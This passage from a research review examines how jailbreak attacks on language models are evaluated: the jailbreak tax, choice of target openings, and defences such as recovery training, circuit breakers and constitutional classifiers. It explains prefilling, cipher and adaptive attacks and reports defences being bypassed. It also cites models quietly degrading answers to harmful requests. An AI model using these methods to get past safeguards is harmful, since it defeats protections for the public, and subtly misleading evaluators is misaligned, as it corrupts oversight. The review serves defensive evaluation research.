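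The correction for IHO was especially large on the model with circuit breakers. Geisler and colleagues note that this defence often makes a model stutter late in its answers, producing text that judges have not learned to assess. They also used one judge in both roles and did no systematic human check, so their results on that model are less reliable than those on undefended models.

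## Whether jailbroken answers lose quality

Even when a judge correctly marks a jailbroken answer as poor, the verdict doesn't show why. The reason matters for estimating risk, because an attacker can fix only some causes by using a better target continuation or a more capable model.

### Three causes of a poor answer

Suppose a jailbreak prompt gets a bread recipe out of a model that has learned to refuse such requests, and the recipe is useless. The affirmative target may have produced an agreeing opening with little useful content after it. Or the model may be able to write a good recipe but deliberately leave out the quantities or give an oven temperature that will burn the loaf. A third possibility is that the prompt made the task harder, and only this kind of loss is called the jailbreak tax. For example, if the request is in code and the answer has to be in verse, the model may misread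 an ingredient or drop a step to make a rhyme.

Some models withhold detail because their developers trained them to. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes a method that OpenAI used for GPT-5. The method penalises unsafe answers in proportion to their severity and rewards helpful ones, which moves the model from flat refusals towards safer alternatives and partial answers that nobody can act on. An attack on such a model may get a vague answer even if the prompt does not reduce the model's ability.

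Models can also hold back as a side effect of training. In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), researchers trained models against probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activations. The selected models openly refused in at most 1% of responses. Instead of giving harmful answers, they changed the subject, produced disrupted text or showed "pseudo-compliance", which looks like help but contains no usable instructions.

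*Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* reports that some frontier models respond to harmful requests with answers that sound harmful but are subtly wrong. The researchers found no apparent cause, and the tendency varied unpredictably even within one model family. More capable models were better at producing such answers, so a judge that rates how convincing an answer sounds may become less reliable as models improve. The paper also reports that probes can detect the behaviour.

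### How to isolate the tax

If a model might refuse, its score under a jailbreak depends on both whether it refuses and how well it can answer. To measure ability alone, researchers can ask harmless questions or use a model that doesn't refuse. Either way, they need to compare the score with the same model's score on the same questions without a jailbreak.

Questions with known answers help because harmful answers are hard to grade. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Jailbreak Tax* that it takes expertise to tell whether instructions for a weapon would work. Human raters and judging models may lack that expertise, but anyone can check an arithmetic answer.

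The comparison without a jailbreak is necessary because the model may never have known the answer. *Behind Harmful Compliance* (2026) used reinforcement learning to make models comply with harmful requests. The resulting models also went along with requests they couldn't fulfil, and nearly always made up information when asked about things that don't exist. Those answers were worthless even though no jailbreak prompt had degraded them.

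### StrongREJECT's two experiments

Souly and colleagues used both approaches to test 37 jailbreak methods. They first applied each method to 313 forbidden requests and gave the resulting prompts to Dolphin, an open-weight model trained not to refuse. Since Dolphin answers such requests without a jailbreak, they attributed differences in its StrongREJECT scores to differences in its ability. Most of the methods lowered the score substantially.

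An earlier version of the paper by Souly and colleagues, which covered 27 methods, describes how the answers failed. Dolphin scored close to zero when the request was in a difficult encoding, and it often responded to one encoding with the same typing-practice sentence, whatever the request. Scores also fell moderately when the prompt asked for a poem first or for an encyclopedia article, although Dolphin clearly understood these instructions.

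For the second experiment, Souly and colleagues applied the same jailbreaks to 171 harmless multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test that covers 57 subjects, and gave them to GPT-4o. *How to evaluate jailbreak methods* (Bowen, Emmons and colleagues, 2024), an article by the same team, reports that GPT-4o got 75% right without a jailbreak and did worse with nearly every jailbreak. With every variant of Base64, an encoding that turns text into strings of letters and digits, it got less than 15% right.

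That last figure probably overstates the loss of knowledge. Blind guessing on these four-option questions would score about 25%, so a score below 15% suggests that many answers didn't contain a valid choice. The earlier version of the paper excluded such answers from its accuracy figures. In that version, which tested ten methods on 168 questions, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 78% to 35% at worst. In one of the excluded answers, the model named the correct option while reasoning but garbled it when encoding its final choice, so an attacker reading the whole answer would still have learned the correct option.

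#### The trade between willingness and quality

Souly and colleagues then compared these losses with how well each method overcame refusals in three safety-trained models. The methods that overcame the most refusals tended to do the most damage to Dolphin's answers and GPT-4o's exam results. Bowen and colleagues call this the willingness-capabilities tradeoff. It would help defenders, since an attacker could get either a refusal or a bad answer.

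Part of this relation may come from the measure of willingness. Refusal-phrase matching counts nonsense as compliance, so a prompt that garbles the request scores well on willingness but ruins Dolphin's answer and the exam result. Jailbreaks that garble requests would therefore produce a trade-off in the data even if they never made a model more willing to help.

PAIR, in which a second model keeps revising the prompt, and PAP, which uses persuasion, were exceptions that drew useful answers from the safety-trained models. *Jailbreak-Tuning* (2025) still described jailbreaks that preserve a model's capabilities as "uncommon" and named only these two as reasonably successful.

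### Harmless questions that a model refuses

The jailbreaks in the two StrongREJECT experiments had no refusal to overcome. Nikolić and colleagues wanted to test questions that models refused and that had known answers, so they made models refuse harmless questions. They used 1,000 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, 1,000 school word problems from GSM8K, and harder math competition problems.

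Nikolić and colleagues produced the refusals in three ways: by banning the topic in the model's system prompt, by training the model on examples of refusals, and by rewording the problems. In the reworded set, called EvilMath, a sum about apples becomes a sum about bombs. The answer stays the same, but the model's ordinary safety training makes it refuse. Because odd wording might cause mistakes, they also wrote a version of each problem about unicorns and similar things, and kept the EvilMath problem only if the model could solve that version.

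The models refused reliably enough to test jailbreaks on them. Llama-3.1-70B refused 99.6% of the GSM8K problems when instructed to refuse them and 95.5% when trained to. Claude 3.5 Haiku refused 92.8% of the EvilMath problems.

Nikolić and colleagues define the tax as the share of the original accuracy that the jailbreak destroys:

jailbreak tax = (original accuracy − accuracy under the jailbreak) / original accuracy

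The accuracy under the jailbreak counts only the questions the model answered, so an attack that the model often refuses isn't mistaken for one that makes its answers less accurate. Suppose a model originally solves 90 of 100 problems. Under a jailbreak it answers 40 of them, 30 correctly, and refuses the other 60. Its accuracy on those 40 is 75%, so the tax is (90 − 75) / 90, or about 17%.

#### Success and tax are separate

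The jailbreak tax varied widely across the eight attacks tested, which included GCG and genetic AutoDAN. It was highest for PAIR, which cut Llama-3.1-70B's accuracy on GSM8K by 91%. The model originally solved 93.9% of these problems, but only about 8% of the answers it gave under PAIR were correct. Adding an instruction to answer the banned questions didn't reduce accuracy, and retraining the model to answer them reduced it only slightly. Many-shot jailbreaking, which fills the prompt with examples of the model answering such questions, also had little effect on accuracy. The results for these three attacks show that the model still had its original ability after it had learned to refuse.

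An attack's success rate had no clear link to its tax. On the biosecurity questions, retraining and PAIR overcame refusals about equally often, but their taxes differed widely. The same was true of GCG and TAP, a relative of PAIR, on GSM8K. On EvilMath, PAIR and TAP got answers from Claude more than 99% of the time, and the worst loss of accuracy from any attack was 26%. These results are hard to reconcile with a simple trade-off between willingness and quality, in which the most successful attacks would also have the largest taxes.

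PAIR's 91% also seems inconsistent with its good results in Souly and colleagues' tests. One likely reason is that they rate answers on how specific and convincing they are, and a wrong answer can be both. Another is that PAIR lets a second model rewrite the question. A loose paraphrase can preserve a request for general instructions, but omitting one number makes a word problem unsolvable.

The tax figures also have weaknesses. In one test, many-shot jailbreaking overcame refusals on fewer than 20% of the biosecurity questions, and the few that the model answered may have been unusually easy or hard. On EvilMath, Claude's real safety training was at work, so some of its mistakes could have been deliberate, and the test can't separate those from genuine ones.

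### Smaller losses in stronger models

Nikolić and colleagues found that the jailbreak tax did not shrink in larger models. For most attacks, it was about as high on Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters as on the versions with 8 and 70 billion. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, a study from May 2026, came to the opposite conclusion. Zhu and colleagues at Anthropic (a different team from the one behind AdvPrefix) applied 28 jailbreaks to five Claude models, from Haiku 4.5 to Opus 4.6. Most of the jailbreaks came from experienced red-teamers, and 19 of the 28 used ciphers.

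They used five sets of multiple-choice questions, mostly on biology. For each combination of model, jailbreak and question set, they tried ten ways of asking for the answer, both with and without the jailbreak, and kept the best result for each. Averaged over all jailbreaks and question sets, Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its accuracy. Opus 4.6 lost 7.7% when it could reason for as long as possible before answering. The table shows accuracy without and with a jailbreak, and the loss as a share of the original accuracy.

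| Question set | Haiku 4.5: accuracy (%) | Haiku 4.5: loss (%) | Opus 4.6, maximum thinking: accuracy (%) | Opus 4.6, maximum thinking: loss (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP Bio (biosecurity) | 82.2 → 55.1 | 33.0 | 89.9 → 87.8 | 2.3 |
| ProtocolQA (laboratory protocols) | 53.7 → 37.5 | 30.2 | 66.7 → 66.7 | 0.0 |
| VCT (virology) | 47.9 → 32.7 | 31.7 | 71.9 → 67.4 | 6.3 |
| CloningScenarios (gene cloning) | 57.6 → 39.7 | 31.1 | 97.0 → 73.2 | 24.5 |
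| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 64.6 → 39.1 | 39.5 | 92.4 → 87.3 | 5.5 |

Most of Opus 4.6's remaining loss came from CloningScenarios. Without that set, its average loss would be 3.5%. That set's questions are long, and ciphers make them much longer, so the median jailbreak added nearly 16,000 tokens.

The accuracy a jailbroken model keeps matters more to an attacker than the share it loses. Even when jailbroken, Opus 4.6 with maximum thinking scored higher on all five sets than Sonnet 4.5 did without a jailbreak. If a defender relied on the loss of accuracy to make a strong model harmless, the attacker would still have roughly the capability of a slightly older model.

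#### What made a jailbreak costly

Much of the performance loss in weaker models came from failing to decode the question. When Zhu and colleagues checked transcripts from three models, they found that successful decoding correlated strongly with correct answers, and that Opus 4.5 could decode ciphers that Haiku 4.5 could not. Jailbreaks without ciphers lowered Haiku 4.5's performance considerably, but lowered the stronger models' performance by less than 10% on average.

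GCG suffixes barely reduce answer quality on any model, presumably because they leave the question intact. But the suffixes came from an existing collection, and the test didn't check whether they would have overcome a refusal. If a model ignores a suffix, its answer doesn't get worse, but the suffix doesn't help the attacker either. The GSM8K result from Nikolić and colleagues is better evidence because their measure counts only questions on which the attack had worked. TAP's jailbreak tax there was among the highest and GCG's was very different, so GCG's must have been much lower.

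Jailbreaks that added more tokens tended to cause a larger loss of quality, with a rank correlation of 0.69. Perplexity had no significant correlation with the loss, before or after adjusting for length. None of the 28 jailbreaks was an AutoDAN prompt, but this result gives no reason to expect a fluent prompt to reduce quality less than gibberish of the same length.

Answer quality fell more on questions that need reasoning than on questions that need recall. The average loss across all the models was 21.8% on GPQA Diamond and 12.0% on WMDP Bio. Zhu and colleagues suggest that a complex jailbreak may take up capacity the model needs for the question, and that small errors then build up from step to step. They didn't test this explanation, and they call the pattern suggestive because they had only five question sets.

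Evading a classifier does not have to lower answer quality either. One automated attack in the study got past Anthropic's deployed safeguards nearly every time with little loss of accuracy.

#### Limits of the Anthropic study

All the models belong to one family, so the trend may differ in models from other developers. Zhu and colleagues also measured the loss of quality separately from whether the attack works, and most of their jailbreaks don't defeat Anthropic's current classifiers. The averages therefore show how 28 kinds of jailbreak affect answers to harmless questions, not how good a successful attacker's answers would be. A model that answers biology questions freely might still withhold information when asked for help with a weapon.

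Multiple-choice questions understate the losses, because a model that understood nothing would still guess some answers correctly. On GPQA Diamond, which has four options per question, guessing would get 25%. When only accuracy above that level is counted, Haiku 4.5's loss on this set rises from 39.5% to 64%, and Opus 4.6's rises from 5.5% to 7.6%. In about half of the ways of asking, the model also received the options in plain text after it had finished reasoning, so it could choose among them even if it had misread the question, whereas someone who wants instructions from a model has no options to give it.

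### Whether better compliance has to mean worse answers

Several of the attacks that Nikolić and colleagues tested overcame refusals with almost no loss of answer quality, so making a model more willing to answer doesn't always make its answers worse. When the model's parameters are changed instead, the damage depends on the training method. In *Behind Harmful Compliance*, models trained to comply on example answers lost capabilities across the board, while reinforcement learning did less damage. Reinforcement learning also led to made-up answers, but fifty more training steps that rewarded responses stating what the model couldn't do greatly reduced this problem and largely preserved both the models' abilities and their harmful compliance.

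Larger models lost less performance to jailbreaks in one study but not in the other, which may be because the two studies barely overlap in the ability of their models. On biosecurity questions from the same source, the largest Llama got 82.8% right without a jailbreak and Haiku 4.5, the weakest Claude, got 82.2%. Nikolić and colleagues' range therefore ends roughly where the Anthropic range begins, so their data would not show a performance loss that shrinks only in stronger models.

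The attacks also differed. Each of the 28 jailbreaks in the Anthropic study applies a fixed template or cipher, so a capable enough model can still recover the whole question. PAIR rewrites the question and can remove information that even a more capable model couldn't recover. This difference can't be the whole explanation, because Nikolić and colleagues told TAP's rewriting model to preserve the core of each question, and TAP still cut accuracy by more than 40% on the hardest competition problems.

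The trade-off therefore seems to depend on the particular prompt and on whether the model struggles to follow it. It will probably persist longest on long tasks. In a preliminary test, Zhu and colleagues gave a version of Opus 4.6 without refusal training 30 open-ended biology tasks that required it to use tools and delegate work to other agents. Nine jailbreaks lowered its score by 40% on average, compared with 8% to 15% for the same model on single questions.

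That 40% is a rough figure, because the model often failed to stick to the ciphers it was told to use. One jailbreak reduced its performance by only 1.7%. Zhu and colleagues also expect that a more skilled attacker could adapt the jailbreaks to preserve more of the model's ability. They advise developers not to rely on the tax when arguing that a model is safe, unless they have measured it for the model, jailbreak and task in question.

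## What the choice of target means for defences

An attack's success rate can fall towards zero because a defence has made the model hard to jailbreak, or only because the model no longer follows through on the one opening that the attack aims for, and the rate alone is not enough to tell which.

Suppose a developer wants a model to refuse bread recipes and trains it to break off whenever its answer begins "Sure, here is a recipe for bread". The developer then tests the model by running GCG with that same opening, which is the standard target. Almost no attacks succeed, because either the search can't make the opening likely or the model retracts the offer in the next sentence. But a prompt that leads the model to begin "Weigh out the flour" may work as well as it did before the training.

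Something similar happened with R2D2, a Mistral model that Mazeika and colleagues trained against GCG. *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2024) compared it with an ordinary Mistral chat model on HarmBench requests. GCG succeeded on 88.7% of requests with the ordinary model and 7.8% with R2D2. The difference was smaller for PAIR (69.5% and 59.9%) and prefilling (95.0% and 46.9%). The comparison is rough because the two models also differ in other training, but testing R2D2 with GCG alone would have made it seem far safer than it was.

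### Consistent losses and adaptive attacks

Researchers had already met this problem with adversarial examples, inputs altered slightly so that a classifier mislabels them. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) re-examined thirteen published defences and bypassed all of them, although almost all of the original papers had included attacks tailored to the defence. In five cases, the original attacks fell short partly because they used a loss that did not measure what the attacker wanted.

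They propose using a consistent loss, in the same sense as Geisler and colleagues, where a better value must mean a stronger attack. A loss is inconsistent if the attack can fail even when a perfect search has found the best possible value. Running the search for longer will not help in that case, though a better search can solve the separate problem of a loss that is merely hard to optimise.

Prefilling the target comes close to a perfect search for prompts that minimise the target loss, yet it still often failed in the AdvPrefix experiments. A developer who reports that GCG failed despite a very low target loss may therefore have found a flaw in the loss rather than a strength in the model.

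*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), the usual source for what a proper test requires, defines an adaptive attack as one constructed after the defence is complete, with full knowledge of it. It also suggests running many attacks and counting the best one for each input. This can matter a lot when the attacks use different openings. If one opening works on four requests out of ten and another works on five, with two requests in common, then seven of the ten are vulnerable. The extra attempts also give the judge more chances to make a mistake, so the report has to state how many there were.

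In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked twelve recent defences and exceeded a 90% success rate against most of them, although most of the original papers had reported rates near zero. They attribute the gap to tests that reused a fixed list of old attack prompts, or ran a generic method such as GCG with little computing power and without adapting it to the defence. One of the twelve defences adds protective text, found by search, to the prompt. Two adaptive attacks beat it on 96% and 98% of requests.

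The researchers checked their successful attacks by hand to make sure they had not merely exploited flaws in the scorer. They did not try to measure how much effort an attacker needs to defeat each defence. The results show how misleading a weak test can be, but because the attacks used reinforcement learning, genetic search and human red-teamers as well as gradients, they do not show how much of the gap comes from the choice of target.

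### Training a model to recover

Qi and colleagues use the term "shallow safety alignment" for safety training that changes little beyond the first few tokens of an answer. They explain the weakness by splitting the probability of a harmful answer in two:

P(harmful answer | request) = P(first token | request) × P(rest | request, first token)

Training can make a harmful answer very unlikely by lowering only the probability of its first token. If the first token has a probability of 0.0001 and the rest follows with probability 0.9, the whole answer has a probability of 0.00009. An attack that raises the first token's probability to 0.5 raises the whole answer's probability to 0.45. If training had also cut the probability of the rest to 0.02, the same attack would raise the whole answer's probability to only 0.01.

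To shrink the second factor, Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on "safety recovery examples", which pair a harmful request with a refusal. In half of them, the refusal comes after the first 1 to 100 tokens of a harmful answer, which breaks off abruptly. A harmless equivalent would be "Step 1: Weigh out the flour I can't help with baking." In the other half, the response is a refusal from the start. The researchers used 256 harmful requests and added ordinary instructions, paired with answers the model had given before this training, to preserve its other behaviour.

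| Attack success rate on Llama-2-7B-Chat (%) | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Prefilling, 5 tokens | 42.1 | 2.8 |
| Prefilling, 40 tokens | 57.0 | 4.5 |
| GCG, AdvBench | 65.6 | 19.0 |
| GCG, the 330 instructions used for prefilling | 36.5 | 18.4 |
| Varied sampling settings, the same 330 instructions | 54.9 | 11.3 |

General quality fell slightly. On AlpacaEval, the share of answers that beat those of an older OpenAI model dropped from 51.8% to 49.5%.

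The training worked best against prefilling, the attack it imitates. GCG still succeeded on nearly one request in five, possibly because it changes the prompt as well as the opening of the response, whereas the recovery examples leave the request unchanged. Qi and colleagues tested the method on only one model and accept that adaptive attacks may defeat it.

Later work has extended the effect of training further into the answer. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that its staged training method suppressed tokens 20 to 100 of unsafe answers 2.7 times as strongly as standard training on pairs of better and worse answers, on average over three models. The paper attributes the models' better resistance to prefilling to this stronger suppression.

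*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) suggests that models already hold some of the information they would need to recover after starting a harmful answer. Its researchers inserted the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn into the middle of an answer and read the model's internal activations there. The longer a harmful answer had run, the more clearly these activations separated it from a harmless one. Activations at the answer's own words gave a much weaker signal.

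### Familiar and unfamiliar openings

Zhu and colleagues suspect in *AdvPrefix* that newer models have learned to recover mainly from the openings that attackers usually choose. A safety-trained model almost never produces a harmful opening by itself, so developers have to construct the openings used to train recovery. If they use the standard attack's openings, the model may learn to recover from "Sure, here is" but not from other wordings. This would explain why GCG often got newer models to produce the standard opening but not a useful answer, and why the selected openings worked much better.

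This is still an inference, because Zhu and colleagues did not know what the developers had trained on. They also selected openings that tended to lead to useful answers, and such openings should work better than the standard one even on a model that has had no recovery training, where familiarity would not matter.

The new openings improved attacks on Llama-3 more than on Llama-2, which fits the explanation. But the explanation does not apply to Llama-2, the older model, so another factor must also have contributed to the improvement there.

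A direct test would be to train two copies of one model, one to recover from the standard opening and one to recover from many, and then attack both with openings of equal length and detail. Zhu and colleagues propose using their selected openings as training data, which might teach a model to recover from openings in general or only from a larger set of phrases. Qi and colleagues cut harmful answers at random points to make their recovery examples, so these are less tied to one phrase. But a single jailbroken model wrote all of those answers, so their first words may be similar.

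### Circuit breakers

Circuit breakers, the defence that Zou, Phan and colleagues introduced, do not depend on any particular opening. They change a model's representations, the lists of numbers it computes internally for each token. The training compares the new model with a frozen copy of the original and minimises

loss = *a* × max(0, cos(original, new)) on harmful text + *b* × distance(original, new) on ordinary text

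The cosine is 1 when two representations point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. For example, (3, 4) and (4, −3) are at right angles, so that pair would add nothing to the loss. The first term therefore turns the model's internal state away from the one that produced harmful text, and the second keeps its other internal states unchanged. Only the first term has weight at the start of training, but the two have equal weight by the end.

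Much of the harmful text consists of answers without the requests that led to them. This teaches the model to react to the content of an answer even when no request has triggered a refusal. If the model starts writing something harmful, its internal state shifts and its output turns into a refusal or nonsense. In one prefilled example, the shift began within the prefilled words, before the model had written anything.

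On Llama-3-8B, the attack success rate fell from 44.5% to 2.5% for GCG and from 84.9% to 3.3% for prefilling. Scores on capability tests hardly changed, but the model refused ordinary requests more often. On WildChat, a collection of real user conversations, the refusal rate rose from 2.2% to 6.2% for Llama-3 and from 2.0% to 3.4% for Mistral. Llama-3's four extra refusals per hundred messages would be a serious drawback in a commercial product.

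Circuit breakers also proved less robust than the original tests suggested. In those tests, an attack that edits the numbers representing the prompt's tokens succeeded on 9.6% of requests with Llama-3. Schwinn (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, reached 100% with a few simple changes to this kind of attack. Someone who can only type a prompt cannot use it, but circuit breakers are also among the twelve defences that Nasr and colleagues broke, and Geisler and colleagues had made GCG far more successful against them by changing only its objective. A defence that does not depend on how the response opens can therefore still look stronger than it is when the attack targets a particular opening.

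### Classifiers that read the content

A separate classifier can judge what a text is about, regardless of how fluent the prompt is or how the answer begins. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes how Anthropic built such a system. The researchers wrote a "constitution", a list of plain-language rules about permitted and forbidden content. A language model then generated examples of both kinds, which the researchers varied by translating, rewording and wrapping them in known jailbreaks. They trained one classifier on prompts and another on answers.

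After every token, the answer classifier estimates how likely the complete answer is to be harmful, and the system stops the answer if the estimate passes a threshold. In the bread example, the estimate might be 0.02 after "Sure, here is", 0.3 after the list of ingredients and 0.9 after the first quantities. The estimate would pass the threshold at about the same point in the recipe if the answer began with a refusal or had no introduction. Changing the target continuation therefore does little to help an attacker unless it also changes how the content looks.

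Sharma and colleagues report two main results, from different versions of their system. Red-teamers spent more than 3,000 hours attacking a prototype, and none got it to answer all ten test questions with even half the detail of an unguarded model. But the prototype refused far too many harmless requests. A later version refused over 95% of jailbreak attempts in an automated test, compared with 14% for the model alone, while raising refusals on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and computation by 23.7%. This later version had not faced the 3,000 hours of attacks, so the small increase in refusals was not measured on the system the red-teamers tested.

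Cunningham and colleagues give comparable figures for four designs. They counted an attack as a serious discovery if it got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight test questions.

| Design | Serious discoveries | Attempts | Share of real traffic refused (%) | Computing cost (first design = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073 | 100 |
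| One classifier for the whole exchange | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038 | 150 |
| Two stages | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036 | 27.8 |
| Two stages, first stage reads activations | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050 | 3.5 |

The paper compares the final design's 0.05% with the previous year's 0.38%. A fairer comparison, given in the table, is with the 0.073% for the older design as rebuilt for this study. The clearest improvement is that the final design needs less computation.

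The evidence of robustness is weaker than one might expect from the number of attempts. At the first design's rate of discovery, 198,000 attempts would produce about 3.7 serious discoveries. If discoveries occur independently, the chance of seeing one or none would be about 12%, so luck could explain the difference between the first and last designs. Expert red-teamers outside the bounty programme also found attacks on the third design that worked on all the test questions, though this took substantial effort and automated tools.

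An attacker can also search against the classifier itself. Zhu and colleagues at Anthropic tested an automated attack of this kind on 25 harmful biology prompts, and between 92% and 100% of the exchanges got past the deployed classifier, depending on the model.

#### What a low transfer rate shows

A commercial system can look strong only because nobody has searched for jailbreak prompts against it. The ECHO prompts that Wu and colleagues transferred from Llama-2-7B succeeded on 10% of requests on GPT-5.4, compared with 53% to 55% on Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-12B.

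The 10% figure does not measure how well GPT-5.4 would withstand a search run directly against it. An outsider who sees only a failed attempt also cannot always tell whether the model or a separate classifier stopped it.

### What a robustness report should state

Nguyen and colleagues recommend that researchers define success explicitly, give every attack the same number of answers and validate their judges. They also recommend reporting how failures add up when someone repeats a request, because a model that refuses once may comply on a later try. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (2025) adds that researchers should use several common judges, publish the exact set-up and let the model finish its answer. In its comparison of four models, the gaps between judges varied from model to model, even though all four derived from Mistral 7B.

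*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), from the industry consortium MLCommons, tries to standardise every step from the design of the experiment to the final report, so that later evaluations have a baseline. However, a developer can train against any fixed set of attacks. Tramèr and colleagues argue that nobody can automate adaptive attacks, because each defence needs its own attack. A developer therefore needs a standard test to compare models and a tailored one to support a claim of robustness.

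For attacks that search for an opening, the evidence supports stating at least five things:

| Item | What the report should state |
|---|---|
| Target | The kind of opening or score the search used, who chose it, and whether they chose it after the defence was complete |
| Judge | The rule or model and its version, the threshold, the length limit for answers, and agreement with human labels on the defended model |
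| Search budget | Steps, candidates per step, restarts, and the number of answers judged per request |
| Filter | Every filter on prompts or answers, its threshold, its false refusals on ordinary traffic, and whether the attacker could search against it |
| Failures | The shares of refusals, incomplete answers, unfaithful answers and blocked exchanges |

A tester can use the breakdown of failures to decide what to try next. Suppose GCG with the standard opening succeeds on 5% of requests against each of two defended models. The first model refuses the other 95% outright, so the search may never have reached its target, and the tester should try more steps or an easier opening. The second refuses 5%, gives the opening and then stops on 40%, and gives the opening but then writes about modelling clay on 50%. Here the search has mostly reached its target, so the tester should choose a different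 opening or score the whole answer before calling the model robust.
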